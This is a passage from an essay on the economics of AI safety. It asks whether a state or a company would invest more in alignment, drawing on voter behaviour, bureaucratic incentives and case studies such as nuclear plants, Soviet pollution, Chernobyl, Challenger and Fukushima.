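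Even when companies have a profit motive to fund alignment work, projects that make models both safer and more capable can speed up the race, which may cancel some of the safety they add. Blomquist and colleagues think that testing protocols, incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms can be kept separate from capability work. Because these measures offer less commercial advantage, a company gives up less by sharing them but also gains less by funding them. Donors and governments can do more good by funding them than by funding reliability research that a company would have paid for anyway, since that may only free the company's money for something else.

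## Tracing who bears the cost when a state is the developer

The main reason to expect more care from a state AI developer than from a company is that a government answers to many of the people a disaster would hurt. A company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, even if the harm to citizens is far greater. A government that wrecks its own power grid still has to run the country afterwards. But foreigners don't vote, voters don't notice everything, and the officials who make the decisions also consider their own careers.

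### Harm at home and harm abroad

In the earlier example, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion safety measure would halve that chance. Now a government owns the model, and a quarter of the damage would fall inside its borders, which is roughly the American share of the world economy. If the government cares only about its own citizens, it counts $1.25 trillion of the loss, so the measure is worth $625 million to it (0.0005 × $1.25 trillion).

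That is more than the $400 million the measure was worth to a company with $800 billion to lose, but still far less than the $2 billion cost, so the government also turns down a measure worth $2.5 billion to the world. The government would pay for it only if at least 80% of the damage fell at home. An attack on one country's power grid might reach that share, but an attack through software used worldwide would not.

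The gap between company and state is wider when a measure makes a disaster smaller without making it less likely. Reducing the $5 trillion accident to $1 trillion was worth nothing to the company's owners, because their shares would be worthless either way. It is worth $1 billion to this government, a quarter of its value to the world, because each extra billion of damage still harms its citizens.

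Baker's spending curve, on which every $20 million cuts the chance of disaster tenfold, shows roughly how much the foreign share matters. The best amount for the world was $35 million. A company with $800 billion at stake would spend about $19 million, which leaves the risk six times as high as is best for the world. A government that counts a quarter of the harm would spend about $23 million, which leaves it four times as high, so on these numbers public ownership helps a little.

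Having a state as the developer could help a lot when the risk is human extinction. Halving a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction is worth $1.7 trillion to Americans at $10 million a life, so a government acting for them would readily buy a $2 billion measure that did this. Even a country of 400,000 people would break even on it. Indifference to foreigners therefore can't explain why a large state would refuse cheap protection against extinction.

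A state may spend too little on preventing human extinction because other countries share the benefit. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist who serves in Australia's government, describes the survival of the species as a global public good, so governments can free ride on one another. The United States has so much at stake that it would gain from paying for the first measures by itself, like the large laboratory in Olson's privileged group. But a purely self-interested American government would stop spending once another dollar brought Americans only a dollar of benefit, even though that dollar would be worth about $24 to the world if every life counts equally. Leigh adds that people not yet born cannot vote, so their interests enter policy only if living voters care about them.

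Rivalry between states may be a bigger problem than indifference to foreigners. In the simplified version of Tan's model, a player races if its expected prize exceeds the harm its own restraint would prevent. If restraint lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%, it is worth $34 trillion to Americans. Their government should therefore hold back unless winning is worth more than about $38 trillion, or 16 months of American output. A company probably wouldn't expect to gain that much from being first to market, but a government that thought losing the race meant losing the country's independence could easily value winning above that.

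### What voters reward

Those calculations apply to a government that does what is best for its citizens. Elections are supposed to produce such a government, but they seem to do so badly when it comes to prevention.

The best-known evidence comes from American natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined data on disasters, government spending and election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness beforehand, although the paper estimates that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

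*Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* (Malhotra, 2012) found that, in data from 1988 to 2004, doubling relief payments before an election raised the incumbent's share of the vote by about half a percentage point on average. That would not save an unpopular president, but it is many times George W. Bush's margin in Florida, which decided the 2000 election.

Suppose a president has $100 million to spend on flood defences. At the average return in the study, the defences would prevent $1.5 billion of damage but win no votes. If the president didn't build them and a flood came, relief payments would win some votes. A president who thought only about the next election would not build the defences.

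The $15 figure is an average over many past projects, so the next dollar could bring less. The comparison of votes is observational, and presidents may send more relief to places where they expect gratitude. Preparedness is also less visible than a relief cheque, and a study like this could miss a very small reward for it. Even with these doubts, it seems unlikely that voters reward relief and preparedness in proportion to the good each does. Personal risk doesn't seem to change people's minds much either, since Americans who live in hurricane and wildfire zones are no more willing than others to support spending on preparedness.

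Leigh gives several reasons why prevention earns so little credit. A government that tightens controls on dangerous pathogens or improves its oversight of AI can't easily prove that it prevented a disaster, whereas everyone can see a rescue. Voters also have little reason to study a global danger, since one vote will barely affect it. Even politicians who want to do good face pressure to work on problems that are local, visible and solvable.

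He also points to the lack of a track record. About 1 American house in 300 catches fire each year, which lets a city work out how many firefighters it needs. Nobody has a comparable figure for the risk of extinction, so a government could underestimate the danger as easily as a company could.

Governments don't always act on warnings. The Australian Treasury lecture lists SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika as outbreaks that should have alerted them to the danger of a new disease. By early 2020 many rich countries still had too little protective equipment, too few tests and no proper plans for a surge of patients. A string of small AI accidents might likewise cause a lot of concern without leading to much research.

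Leigh's account alone, however, predicts more neglect than we see. Governments spend huge sums on armed forces whose main job is to deter wars, and a deterred war is as invisible as a prevented pandemic. Military spending also has political advantages, such as an identifiable enemy, impressive equipment, and factories in many electoral districts. AI capability shares most of these advantages, because a large data centre brings construction jobs and a record-breaking model is impressive to announce. Alignment research has fewer of them, but it would probably win more support if voters came to see misaligned AI itself as an enemy.

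### The goals an agency sets for itself

Even a president who wanted more alignment research would have to get an agency to do it. Wolf's theory of nonmarket failure is about what tends to go wrong at this stage.

Companies get their revenue from customers, while agencies get theirs from taxes or donations. Nobody buys national security by the unit, so an agency's managers have no price for judging what another unit is worth. They can count what Wolf calls intermediate products, such as students taught, licences issued or aircraft deployed, but these are only distant proxies for an educated public or a safe country. A state AI agency would have the same problem, since it could count chips installed, models trained and papers written, but not catastrophes avoided.

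The agency's managers still need their own standards for deciding whom to promote and which office gets more money. Wolf calls these standards internalities. He presents them as the opposite of externalities because they bring into a public decision something that matters only to the agency, while externalities are effects on society that a decision leaves out.

Companies also have internal standards, but a company that promotes people for the wrong things eventually loses customers to one that doesn't, which limits how far its standards can drift. An agency with no competitor can keep using a bad standard until there is a scandal or a legislative hearing, and Wolf notes that these may have little to do with the agency's performance.

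In 1972 the head of the US Navy told his commanders that their spending target for the year had risen by more than $400 million. He warned that if they failed to spend it, the navy might lose some of its programme the following year. Around the same time, a businessman who took over the Postal Service found that it paid postmasters according to how many employees, branch offices and trucks they had, so a postmaster who delivered the same letters with fewer trucks would have earned less.

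An agency's desire for a bigger budget may not hurt alignment research, because that research also costs money. An agency head who wants to expand will ask for whatever the legislature will fund. That could be a large alignment programme if legislators fear AI, but it will be more data centres if they fear a rival country. Waste is the more likely harm, since an agency that values spending has no reason to look for the cheapest method that works.

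Wolf quotes an officer who wrote that advancing technology had become "part of the professional ethic" of the US Air Force. During the Vietnam War, engineers proposed mounting guns on a slow propeller-driven cargo plane. Wolf considers it by far the most effective source of American firepower in that war, but it arrived five years late, largely because the Air Force saw it as a step backwards. Britain's health service made a similar but less expensive mistake when it bought disposable syringes in the late 1960s. Researchers later showed that reusable ones had caused no more infections and cost less.

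This preference is more worrying for alignment than the preference for large budgets. The best available precaution might be dull, such as running a smaller model, keeping it off the internet, or repeating an old test many times. Engineers who win respect by building the world's most advanced system would find it hard to get excited about any of these. But Wolf's examples also include the opposite bias, in schools that resisted video and computer teaching because it might reduce the demand for teachers. An agency's preferences depend on what its staff stand to gain, so one run by alignment researchers might favour elaborate alignment research over simple fixes.

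**Control of information.** Wolf gives the example of the National Security Council, which advises the US president on foreign policy. Under Henry Kissinger, its staff got ahead by collecting information that other departments didn't have and keeping it to themselves. A state AI agency could treat alignment results the same way. Publishing a test for hidden aims would help every developer, but an agency that kept the test secret would be the only one able to tell the president which systems were safe. The public would then have paid for something close to a public good that other developers couldn't use. Secrecy might be justified if the test also revealed how to build stronger models, but an agency that gains influence from secrets is unlikely to judge that impartially.

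Wolf gives three sources of internalities. Some begin as sensible measures of progress and persist after they stop being useful. A new AI agency, for example, has to hire people and buy computers, so its growth is a fair sign of progress for a year or two, but people keep using it as a measure after that out of habit. Other internalities survive because they raise the pay and rank of the staff. Others serve an outside group that has gained influence over the agency, such as, perhaps, the firms that sell it chips.

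Internalities are one of four kinds of nonmarket failure in Wolf's theory. The others are needlessly high costs that tend to rise, unplanned side effects, and unfairness in who gains and who loses. Side effects can appear in policy areas far from the original one, as when an American embargo on soybean exports in 1973 complicated talks with Japan about military bases. Similarly, a national AI project meant to improve safety could alarm a foreign government into starting its own.

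Wolf also explains how governments come to launch programmes that can't succeed. Politicians get credit for publicising a problem and passing a law about it, but much less for implementing the law. They also think over periods too short to find out whether a remedy exists. He mentions plans to cure cancer by 1980. A promise to solve alignment before the next election would be similar, though companies make such promises too, as OpenAI did with its four-year Superalignment plan.

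### How bad an agency would have to be

We can't tell from the theory whether an agency would do worse than the market. Wolf calls that question crucial and says it has no general answer. A public body can take everyone's benefit into account when it decides how much to do, but internalities raise its costs. The answer depends on whether externalities distort the market more than internalities distort the agency.

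In the invented example of ten companies that share their results, a single company funds two of the four worthwhile projects. These two cost $20 million in total and are worth $320 million to the ten companies, for a net gain of $300 million. An agency that took account of everyone's benefit would fund all four projects, which are worth $410 million. If its internalities doubled the cost of each project to $20 million, it would spend $80 million for a net gain of $330 million, still more than the market's. Its cost per project would have to be 2.75 times the company's for the two net gains to be equal.

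A bad choice of projects would do more damage than waste would. If the agency skipped the first project because it looked too simple, the other three would be worth only $210 million. Even with no waste, the net gain would be $180 million, well below what the market achieves. So the usual complaint that governments are inefficient isn't enough to show that a state developer would be worse for alignment. One also has to show that its internal goals would push it towards the wrong work.

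Much of Wolf's evidence is anecdotes he picked to illustrate failure. He also cites a few studies in which private organisations provided fire protection and rubbish collection more efficiently than public ones. Anyone can see the results of those services, so a customer can catch a bad private supplier, but neither customers nor citizens can easily tell good alignment research from bad. A company that is years from making a profit and lives on investors' money may also be less constrained by profit and loss than Wolf's theory assumes, and its engineers can be as fond of the newest technology as an air force is.

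### Promotions come before results

Wolf's theory is about the standards an agency uses. Bengt Holmström, a Finnish economist, explained how such standards affect a person who hopes to be promoted. In a paper he first circulated in 1982, employers can't observe a manager's ability directly, so they judge what the manager deserves next from results, which depend on ability, effort and luck. The manager therefore works hard at whatever will improve the employers' opinion. This motive, which economists call career concerns, can make people work hard without a bonus, but only on things that reveal something about them in time to affect their careers.

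A minister can learn very little about how good a head of alignment is from a few years without a disaster. Suppose a good head would keep the risk of disaster at 1% a year, a bad one would let it reach 2%, and the minister appoints someone who is equally likely to be either. After three years without a disaster, the chance that the appointee is good has risen from 50% to 51%, because a bad one would probably have avoided disaster too.

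If a good head of capability has an 80% chance of delivering a new model on time and a bad one has a 40% chance, one on-time delivery raises the probability that the head is good from 50% to 67%. The head of alignment would need about 68 years without a disaster to get the same increase. A minister who promotes people based on the evidence will therefore mostly promote those who deliver models, even if the minister has nothing against alignment.

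The minister could look at test results and published papers instead of waiting for disasters. This helps if the tests are good, but bad tests would give the head of alignment a reason to choose work that produces impressive scores, and the score would become another internality.

In 1991, Holmström and the American economist Paul Milgrom studied a related problem, in which an agent has several tasks and the employer can measure some much better than others. Rewarding the measurable tasks more strongly draws effort away from the rest. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Paying a fixed salary with no reward for scores can be better.

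Most civil servants already receive fixed salaries, which ought to protect work that nobody can measure. But an official whose pay is fixed this year can still expect a much better job next year if the new model succeeds. The prospect of promotion can therefore bring back the lopsided rewards that fixed salaries were meant to avoid.

Timing makes this worse. An official might have to decide whether to hold a system back for six more months of testing. If the system is flawed, the harm could appear at any time in the next 15 years, but she will be in her post for only three of them. She would take all of the blame for the delay but face only a fifth of the risk of being blamed for the harm.

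Suppose she considers being blamed for a disaster 200 times as bad as being blamed for a missed deadline, and the extra testing would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. If she were staying all 15 years, the testing would spare her the equivalent of two missed deadlines and cause one, so she would order it. Over three years it spares her only 0.4 of a missed deadline, so she releases the system. She isn't reckless and may care a good deal about the public, but she has no career reason to wait.

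She would decide differently if she could be blamed later. If an inquiry would trace half of the later disasters back to her decision, and she would mind as much then as she does now, the testing would save her the equivalent of 1.2 missed deadlines and she would order it. Good records of who decided what would therefore matter, though perhaps not much for a catastrophe so large that no inquiry followed it.

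Company executives, like officials, often leave before the harm appears, but they usually own shares. If investors learn that a product is likely to cause trouble in ten years, the share price falls today, and an executive who cut corners loses money. This works only if investors notice the danger, and they ignore any loss beyond what the company is worth. Officials own no shares in their agency, so they lack even this imperfect link between present decisions and later harm.

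### Officials who are afraid of blame

Critics say drug regulators behave in almost the opposite way, approving new medicines too slowly because they fear the scandal that would follow if they approved a harmful one.

Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives in its first year but has a 1% chance of a hidden side effect that would kill 5,000 people. Another year of trials would reveal the side effect. Waiting would save 50 lives on average and lose 1,000, so the regulator should approve the drug now. But the families of people killed by a drug know whom to blame, while the people who died waiting for it are hard to identify, so an official who wants to avoid blame will ask for another year of trials.

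Some people see the same pattern elsewhere in government. In Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely mentions criticism of the US Food and Drug Administration for approving only two COVID tests when some European countries had dozens, at much lower prices. He also thinks the United States has much less nuclear power than it should, although its plants have been very safe. His host, Spencer Greenberg, replies that many people think regulators made nuclear power safe by making it too expensive to build.

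A state developer might be too careful with AI if its officials had the same incentives as drug regulators. Regulators don't invent drugs, so another agency or company gets the credit when a medicine works, while their superiors and the public judge them on their mistakes. But the head of a national AI project would be under pressure to deliver the system, so career concerns would give them a reason to be less cautious.

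| Agency's main job | What helps a career there | What harms it | Likely effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a system before a rival does | Delivering it on time | Delay | Testing gets squeezed when the schedule slips |
| Approving other people's systems | Having no scandals | Approving something harmful | Long delays, with little attention to what they cost |
| Funding research | Launching new programmes | Wasted or stolen money | Many projects, with little evidence of which ones help |

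An agency that does both of the first two jobs is likely to behave like a builder. Its head will hear from the minister within days of missing a deadline, but a flaw that a longer test would have found may never be discovered. A minister in charge of both a builder and a separate regulator can also pressure the regulator when the builder falls behind.

The over-caution objection has some force against anyone who thinks that all public bodies neglect safety. The bias that is so harmful with medicines might be useful with AI. If a system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, no plausible benefit from releasing it a year early would justify the risk on ordinary cost-benefit rules. A timid official would be right to delay the release, even if timidity is a bad reason for doing so.

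Timidity is a poor substitute for alignment research, though. An official who fears blame wants decisions she can defend later, and the easiest way to do that is to follow an approved procedure. That may produce a long checklist but little new knowledge about how models form their aims. She might even prefer not to order a test for hidden aims, because a bad result would make her responsible for a danger she could otherwise say nobody knew about. Companies that worry about lawsuits have the same reason to avoid such tests.

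Delay can still be useful, even if a licensing agency causes it for bad reasons. In Gan's baseline, half of what researchers learn about safety comes without dedicated computing power, so slowing everyone down would give researchers more time to learn.

### Whether a state would hurry at all

Another objection is that even if officials have weak incentives, this need not be bad for safety. If nobody in a ministry gets rich by building a powerful system, the ministry might build it slowly or not at all. Alignment research would also be slow, but there would be less danger for it to prevent.

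Erich Grunewald made an early version of this argument in a comment on an online post by Lovely. The post introduced Lovely's cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, which described the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". Grunewald disagreed, writing that the Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and did not seem to handle them more safely than capitalist countries did. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its output on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany. He added that the state sets many of the priorities of China's AI industry, for reasons such as security and strategic competition that would exist without a free market.

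Another commenter replied that AI progress should still be faster under capitalism. It depends on buying enormous numbers of computers, and under capitalism the people who own them keep the income. Officials in a planned economy could decide to spend 20% of its output on computers, but they might gain hardly more from this than any other citizen, so they would have little reason to push for it. The commenter meant this mostly as praise for capitalism, but noted that someone who fears fast progress could read it as an argument against it. In a further reply, a commenter accepted that capitalism probably speeds AI up, but doubted that the difference is large enough to make the economic system a useful way of thinking about extinction.

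Lovely answered Grunewald by reporting that the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in an interview for the article. According to Lovely, who repeated this on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Chalmers thinks a socialist world would still have strong incentives to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Lovely said this might be true, but argued that companies have a much stronger incentive. A company wants profit, and a machine that replaces workers cuts one of its largest costs. A government wants the economic growth and military strength such a machine would bring, but it also wants stability and popular support, which mass unemployment would threaten. In the comments, Lovely added that governments are more likely than companies to accept the cost of reducing a risk to the rest of society.

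Lovely is probably right that a government has more reasons to hesitate, but he treats a government as one person weighing all its aims together, and Wolf's theory gives reason not to. The labour ministry may worry about unemployment while the defence ministry builds the system. If the defence ministry's officials win promotion for delivering it, concern for the country's broader interests may not slow them down much.

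The point about weak personal incentives is harder to dismiss, because it applies to the defence official too. Suppose a promotion is worth $200,000 to her over her career, and extra testing lowers her chance of getting it by 10 percentage points. The testing then costs her $20,000 on average. If she values her life at $10 million, she breaks even when the testing cuts her own chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. The chief executive in the earlier example had $40 million to lose, so he would need a cut of 0.4 points even if he valued his life at $10 billion. An ordinary official who thinks the danger is real therefore has a stronger selfish reason to be careful than an ordinary person with the chief executive's $40 million of shares at stake.

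The important measure for alignment is how much safety work gets done for each step in capability. A state could be slower than a company and still do less alignment research per advance, because career concerns slow safety work more than capability work when ministers can see a delivered model but not an avoided catastrophe. If weak incentives slowed both by the same proportion, the state would be an improvement over a company, since it would take each step later with the same amount of deliberate safety research, plus whatever people learned in the extra time.

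Slowness also depends on having no rival. Officials who would take ten years to build a system in peacetime may finish it in three if they believe an enemy is about to have one, and their superiors will accept almost any expense. Grunewald and Chalmers are most persuasive here, since military competition gives a state a strong reason to hurry that is unrelated to profit.

Bringing a country's laboratories under one agency would leave fewer competitors, which can lower the danger in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But enmity might also rise, because a company can accept second place more easily than a government can accept a hostile power's victory. In that model, if two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2, raising enmity from 0.4 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Replacing several companies with one agency could therefore end a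 commercial race but make the remaining race against a foreign state more dangerous.

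## Checking both accounts against other dangerous technologies

No government has yet built an AI system comparable to the leading companies' models, so nobody can directly compare a public AI laboratory with a private one. But governments and companies both run power stations, waterworks and nuclear reactors, which can also harm people who have no say in how they are run.

If the main problem is that companies ignore harm to outsiders, public owners in these industries should have better safety records than private ones, because they answer to more of the people they could hurt. If it is what officials get promoted for, public owners should do no better, and should do worst where safety has no effect on anyone's career.

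### Public and private owners under the same law

The US Clean Air Act and Safe Drinking Water Act apply to public and private owners alike. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) used official records to compare how often each group broke these laws. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and about 89% of the water utilities. The comparison adjusted for size, past violations, state, and local income and poverty.

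Public owners did worse on all four measures:

| Measure | Extra violations under public ownership | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital broke any clean-air rule that year | About 1 percentage point | 9% |
| Power plant or hospital was a high-priority violator | About 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Water utility's health violations per year | 0.02 | 14% |
| Water utility's testing and reporting violations per year | 0.18 | 29% |

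These gaps are small in absolute terms, with a public water utility committing about one extra health violation every 50 years. The gap was widest for testing and reporting violations, such as taking too few water samples or announcing a problem late. Konisky and Teodoro think these violations are the best measure of management, because a health violation can come from a dirty river that managers don't control.

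A city's water utility serves the same people who elect the city council, yet public utilities have not had a better record than private ones. This suggests that answering to the potential victims is not enough to make an owner careful.

Konisky and Teodoro offer two explanations. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise the money. Regulators also find it awkward to punish a government, because a fine on a city falls on the residents they are supposed to protect. An agency can also appeal to its political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over a dam that broke environmental law, then got an exemption from Congress.

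Their evidence on punishment is weaker than their evidence on violations. After a violation, public power plants and hospitals were about 20% less likely than private ones to be fined. But they were almost as likely to be sanctioned in some way, and the difference they found for water utilities could easily be due to chance.

The study's main weakness is that its air pollution result depends on which facilities it includes. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other large source of air pollution to the power plants and hospitals, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. Public owners may also have harder jobs, since governments often serve places that companies don't want to serve. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warns against treating privatisation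 as the only solution, and suggests stronger incentives and more help for public agencies.

An earlier review, *Regulating Government* by Davies and Probst, found that American public bodies were also more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act. It described the Department of Energy's nuclear sites as the country's worst hazardous waste problem. Many of those sites made material for nuclear weapons during an arms race, so they resemble a national AI project more closely than a waterworks does. However, no company built nuclear weapons on its own account, so there is no private record to compare with that of the sites.

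### What a stopped reactor costs its owner

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would skimp on safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at reactors that weren't. This removes the effect of national trends, which both groups share. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, though the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Meanwhile, the sold reactors produced more electricity. Lucas Davis and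 Catherine Wolfram, whom Hausman cites, estimate the increase at 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

Her explanation is that an unsafe reactor often has to shut down, and it earns nothing while it is down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of an unplanned shutdown costs the owner $960,000 in sales. The owner saves little by not running the reactor, because nuclear fuel is cheap. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less reason to worry about a shutdown.

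This result counts against the claim that the profit motive always harms safety, but it doesn't show that private owners are safer than public ones. The study compares two ways of paying for electricity, and private investors also owned many of the utilities.

Hausman (2014) lists other limits in a summary of her study for a London School of Economics blog. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she had to assume that it falls when small incidents do. Her explanation also depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, since otherwise an owner might keep a faulty reactor running. She calls the owners' limited liability for a catastrophe a clear market failure, because their private incentive to prevent one is too weak. Her study therefore supports part of the externality account. Profit gave owners a reason to prevent small failures that interrupt business,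 as it gives companies a reason to stop chatbots from inventing refund policies, but she doesn't expect it to lead to enough protection against a disaster.

### When output decides an official's career

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a socialist economy would take account of all the costs of production, including those that private owners ignore. In *Environmental Problems Under Socialism*, Hill compares this prediction with what became known about pollution after the Soviet Union collapsed.

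Marshall Goldman, an American economist who studied the Soviet Union, had challenged the prediction much earlier. In a 1970 article in *Science*, he asked whether public ownership of industry had prevented pollution, and found similar problems in the Soviet Union and the United States. In his 1972 book *The Spoils of Progress*, he blamed rapid industrial growth rather than the form of government.

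Goldman (1988), a later talk in *The Development of Environmental Policies*, shows the incentives most clearly. Soviet environmental laws were more explicit than American ones, but the Soviet Union had no agency like the US Environmental Protection Agency with the power to stop a polluter. Ministers in charge of production opposed creating one because it would make their quotas harder to meet, much as American manufacturers opposed the EPA because it cut into their profits.

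The CIA's *Environmental Protection in the Soviet Union*, a confidential assessment for American officials, describes the same priorities. According to the CIA, managers received no bonuses for controlling pollution, and the charges they paid for land and water were too small to change their behaviour.

Lake Baikal in Siberia, whose water was clean enough to drink, shows how this worked. The pulp and paper ministry built a factory on the shore, partly to make a type of cellulose that the country feared it could not import, but according to Goldman the factory never made any. In 1970 he met the deputy minister responsible, who claimed to care about nature and could not see why people were attacking him. He reminded Goldman of American manufacturers. Time magazine later reported that smoke from the factory had settled over 770 square miles and killed an estimated 86,000 fir trees. The government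 decided to close the factory only after the second most powerful man in the Communist Party intervened, and even then the factory operated, with a break, until 2013.

Goldman's evidence is much less systematic than Konisky and Teodoro's. He compared two countries that differed in many ways besides factory ownership. The Soviet Union was poorer, and the CIA's *Industrial Pollution in the USSR* concluded in 1989 that the country could not afford effective pollution control. The Soviet Union also lacked competitive elections, independent courts and a free press. Konisky and Teodoro compared owners under the same laws in the same country and found only modest differences. Much of the Soviet damage therefore probably occurred because no one outside the ministries could find out about pollution and stop it, rather than because of public ownership itself.

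### Promotion for fewer deaths

If officials neglect safety because it does nothing for their careers, a government could try tying their promotions to it. China's central government did this in 2004 by giving each province yearly limits on deaths from several kinds of accident. Officials in a province that exceeded its limits could lose their chance of promotion.

In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang examined whether officials responded to the programme by preventing deaths or by changing the figures. They compared the number of deaths each province reported with its limit. If the figures were honest, a province with a limit of 500 would be about as likely to report 505 deaths as 495. Instead, many more reports fell just under the limit than just over it. This pattern appeared in every category of accident and is hard to explain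 without manipulation.

Some of the improvement may have been real. Provinces that also tied city officials' promotions to safety reported larger declines in deaths. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman said that anyone designing such incentives should expect officials both to improve safety and to manipulate the measures.

The main weakness is that the death counts came from the governments whose leaders' careers depended on those counts. The study can detect manipulation near the limit, but it can't show how much of the overall decline was real.

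The programme is evidence against the strongest version of the bureaucratic account, in which no official ever has a career reason to care about safety. A government can create that reason if it has a measure of safety to count. But officials distorted the death count, even though deaths are about as concrete as a safety measure can be. A score on a test for hidden aims in an AI system would be much easier to distort.

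### Three disasters that specialists had warned about

Unlike averages, official inquiries can show details such as who knew about a danger and what they did with that knowledge. Fukushima, a nuclear plant owned by a private company, is a useful comparison with Chernobyl, a state project, and the space shuttle Challenger, a state project with a private contractor.

| | Chernobyl, 1986 | Challenger, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
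|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the danger | The reactor's designers | The contractor's engineers and some NASA managers | The company's engineers and some executives |
| What their organisation valued | Electricity output | Launches on schedule | Low costs and uninterrupted output |
| Who would pay most | Plant workers, firefighters and neighbours | The crew | Neighbours and taxpayers |

**Chernobyl.** The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, investigated Chernobyl twice. Its 1986 report relied on information from Soviet officials and mainly blamed the plant's operators. INSAG-7, its 1992 report, put much more of the blame on the reactor's design.

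The reactor had two dangerous features. Its cooling water absorbed neutrons, the particles that keep a nuclear reaction going, so the reaction sped up if the water boiled away. The control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction, had graphite sections at their lower ends. When the rods entered the core from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the reaction there, so an emergency shutdown could begin with a surge of power.

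Specialists measured this effect at another Soviet plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, in 1983. The design organisation told the other plants that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did. INSAG-7 found a widespread belief that the conditions for a serious surge would never occur.

The Chernobyl accident happened on 26 April 1986, during a test of the plant's backup power. The operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, leaving the equivalent of about eight in the core when the rules required at least 15. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on that minimum. When they pressed the shutdown button, power surged and the reactor exploded.

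INSAG-7 is better evidence of who knew about the reactor's defects than of their incentives. The designers had reason to protect their reputations, and the plants had electricity targets to meet. The day before the accident, the regional grid controller delayed the test by about nine hours because the grid needed the power. Engineers modified the remaining reactors of this type within a few years of the accident, which shows that a repair was possible.

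The reactor's designers suffered little from the accident. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated about 115,000 people that year. A Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp, but none of the designers went on trial. Goldman recalled with some anger that the government also kept the accident secret outside the immediate area from Saturday until Monday.

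The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in one of the booster rockets, where hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

NASA first found damage to an O-ring in a shuttle booster in 1981. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that an O-ring failure could kill people. On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. In a private discussion that followed, one of Thiokol's managers told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management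 hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation, which the Rogers Commission concluded they did "to accommodate a major customer".

The managers already had the data they needed. Only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had O-ring damage, compared with all 4 flights at 63°F or below. But the discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damage, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. Leaving out the undamaged flights hid the effect of temperature.

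NASA was under pressure to launch more often. It had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. Congress and the public could see a launch, while a correct decision to wait would have looked like another delay. The commission also found that nobody had invited a safety specialist to that evening's discussion. The managers who took part didn't tell the senior officials who made the final decision that Thiokol's engineers had objected.

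This fits the bureaucratic account closely, but a private company also gave way. Thiokol wanted to keep its customer, so its profit motive and the agency's schedule both favored launching. Thiokol later gave up $10 million in fees and kept the contract. It demoted Allan McDonald, one of its engineers who had argued against the launch, after he told the commission what had happened. The company reversed the demotion when members of Congress intervened.

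The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that each time a shuttle returned safely with a damaged seal, NASA's managers came to regard that amount of damage as normal. In her account, they were following NASA's own rules, not knowingly gambling with lives to stay on schedule. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in the program's 135 flights.

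If Vaughan is right, making the managers personally liable might not have stopped the launch, because they didn't believe they were taking a large risk. But the pressure to launch could also have made the lower risk estimate easier to believe, so her explanation and the incentive explanation can both be partly true.

**Fukushima.** The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had a similar warning about its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In 2008, TEPCO engineers calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, but the plant could withstand only about 6 metres. Executives asked for more study instead of building defences. In March 2011, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

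An inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the plant's operator, TEPCO, and its regulators. TEPCO could not cover the damage, so the government provided money for compensation and took control of the company in 2012. The externality account predicts this outcome for a company whose possible losses exceed its assets.

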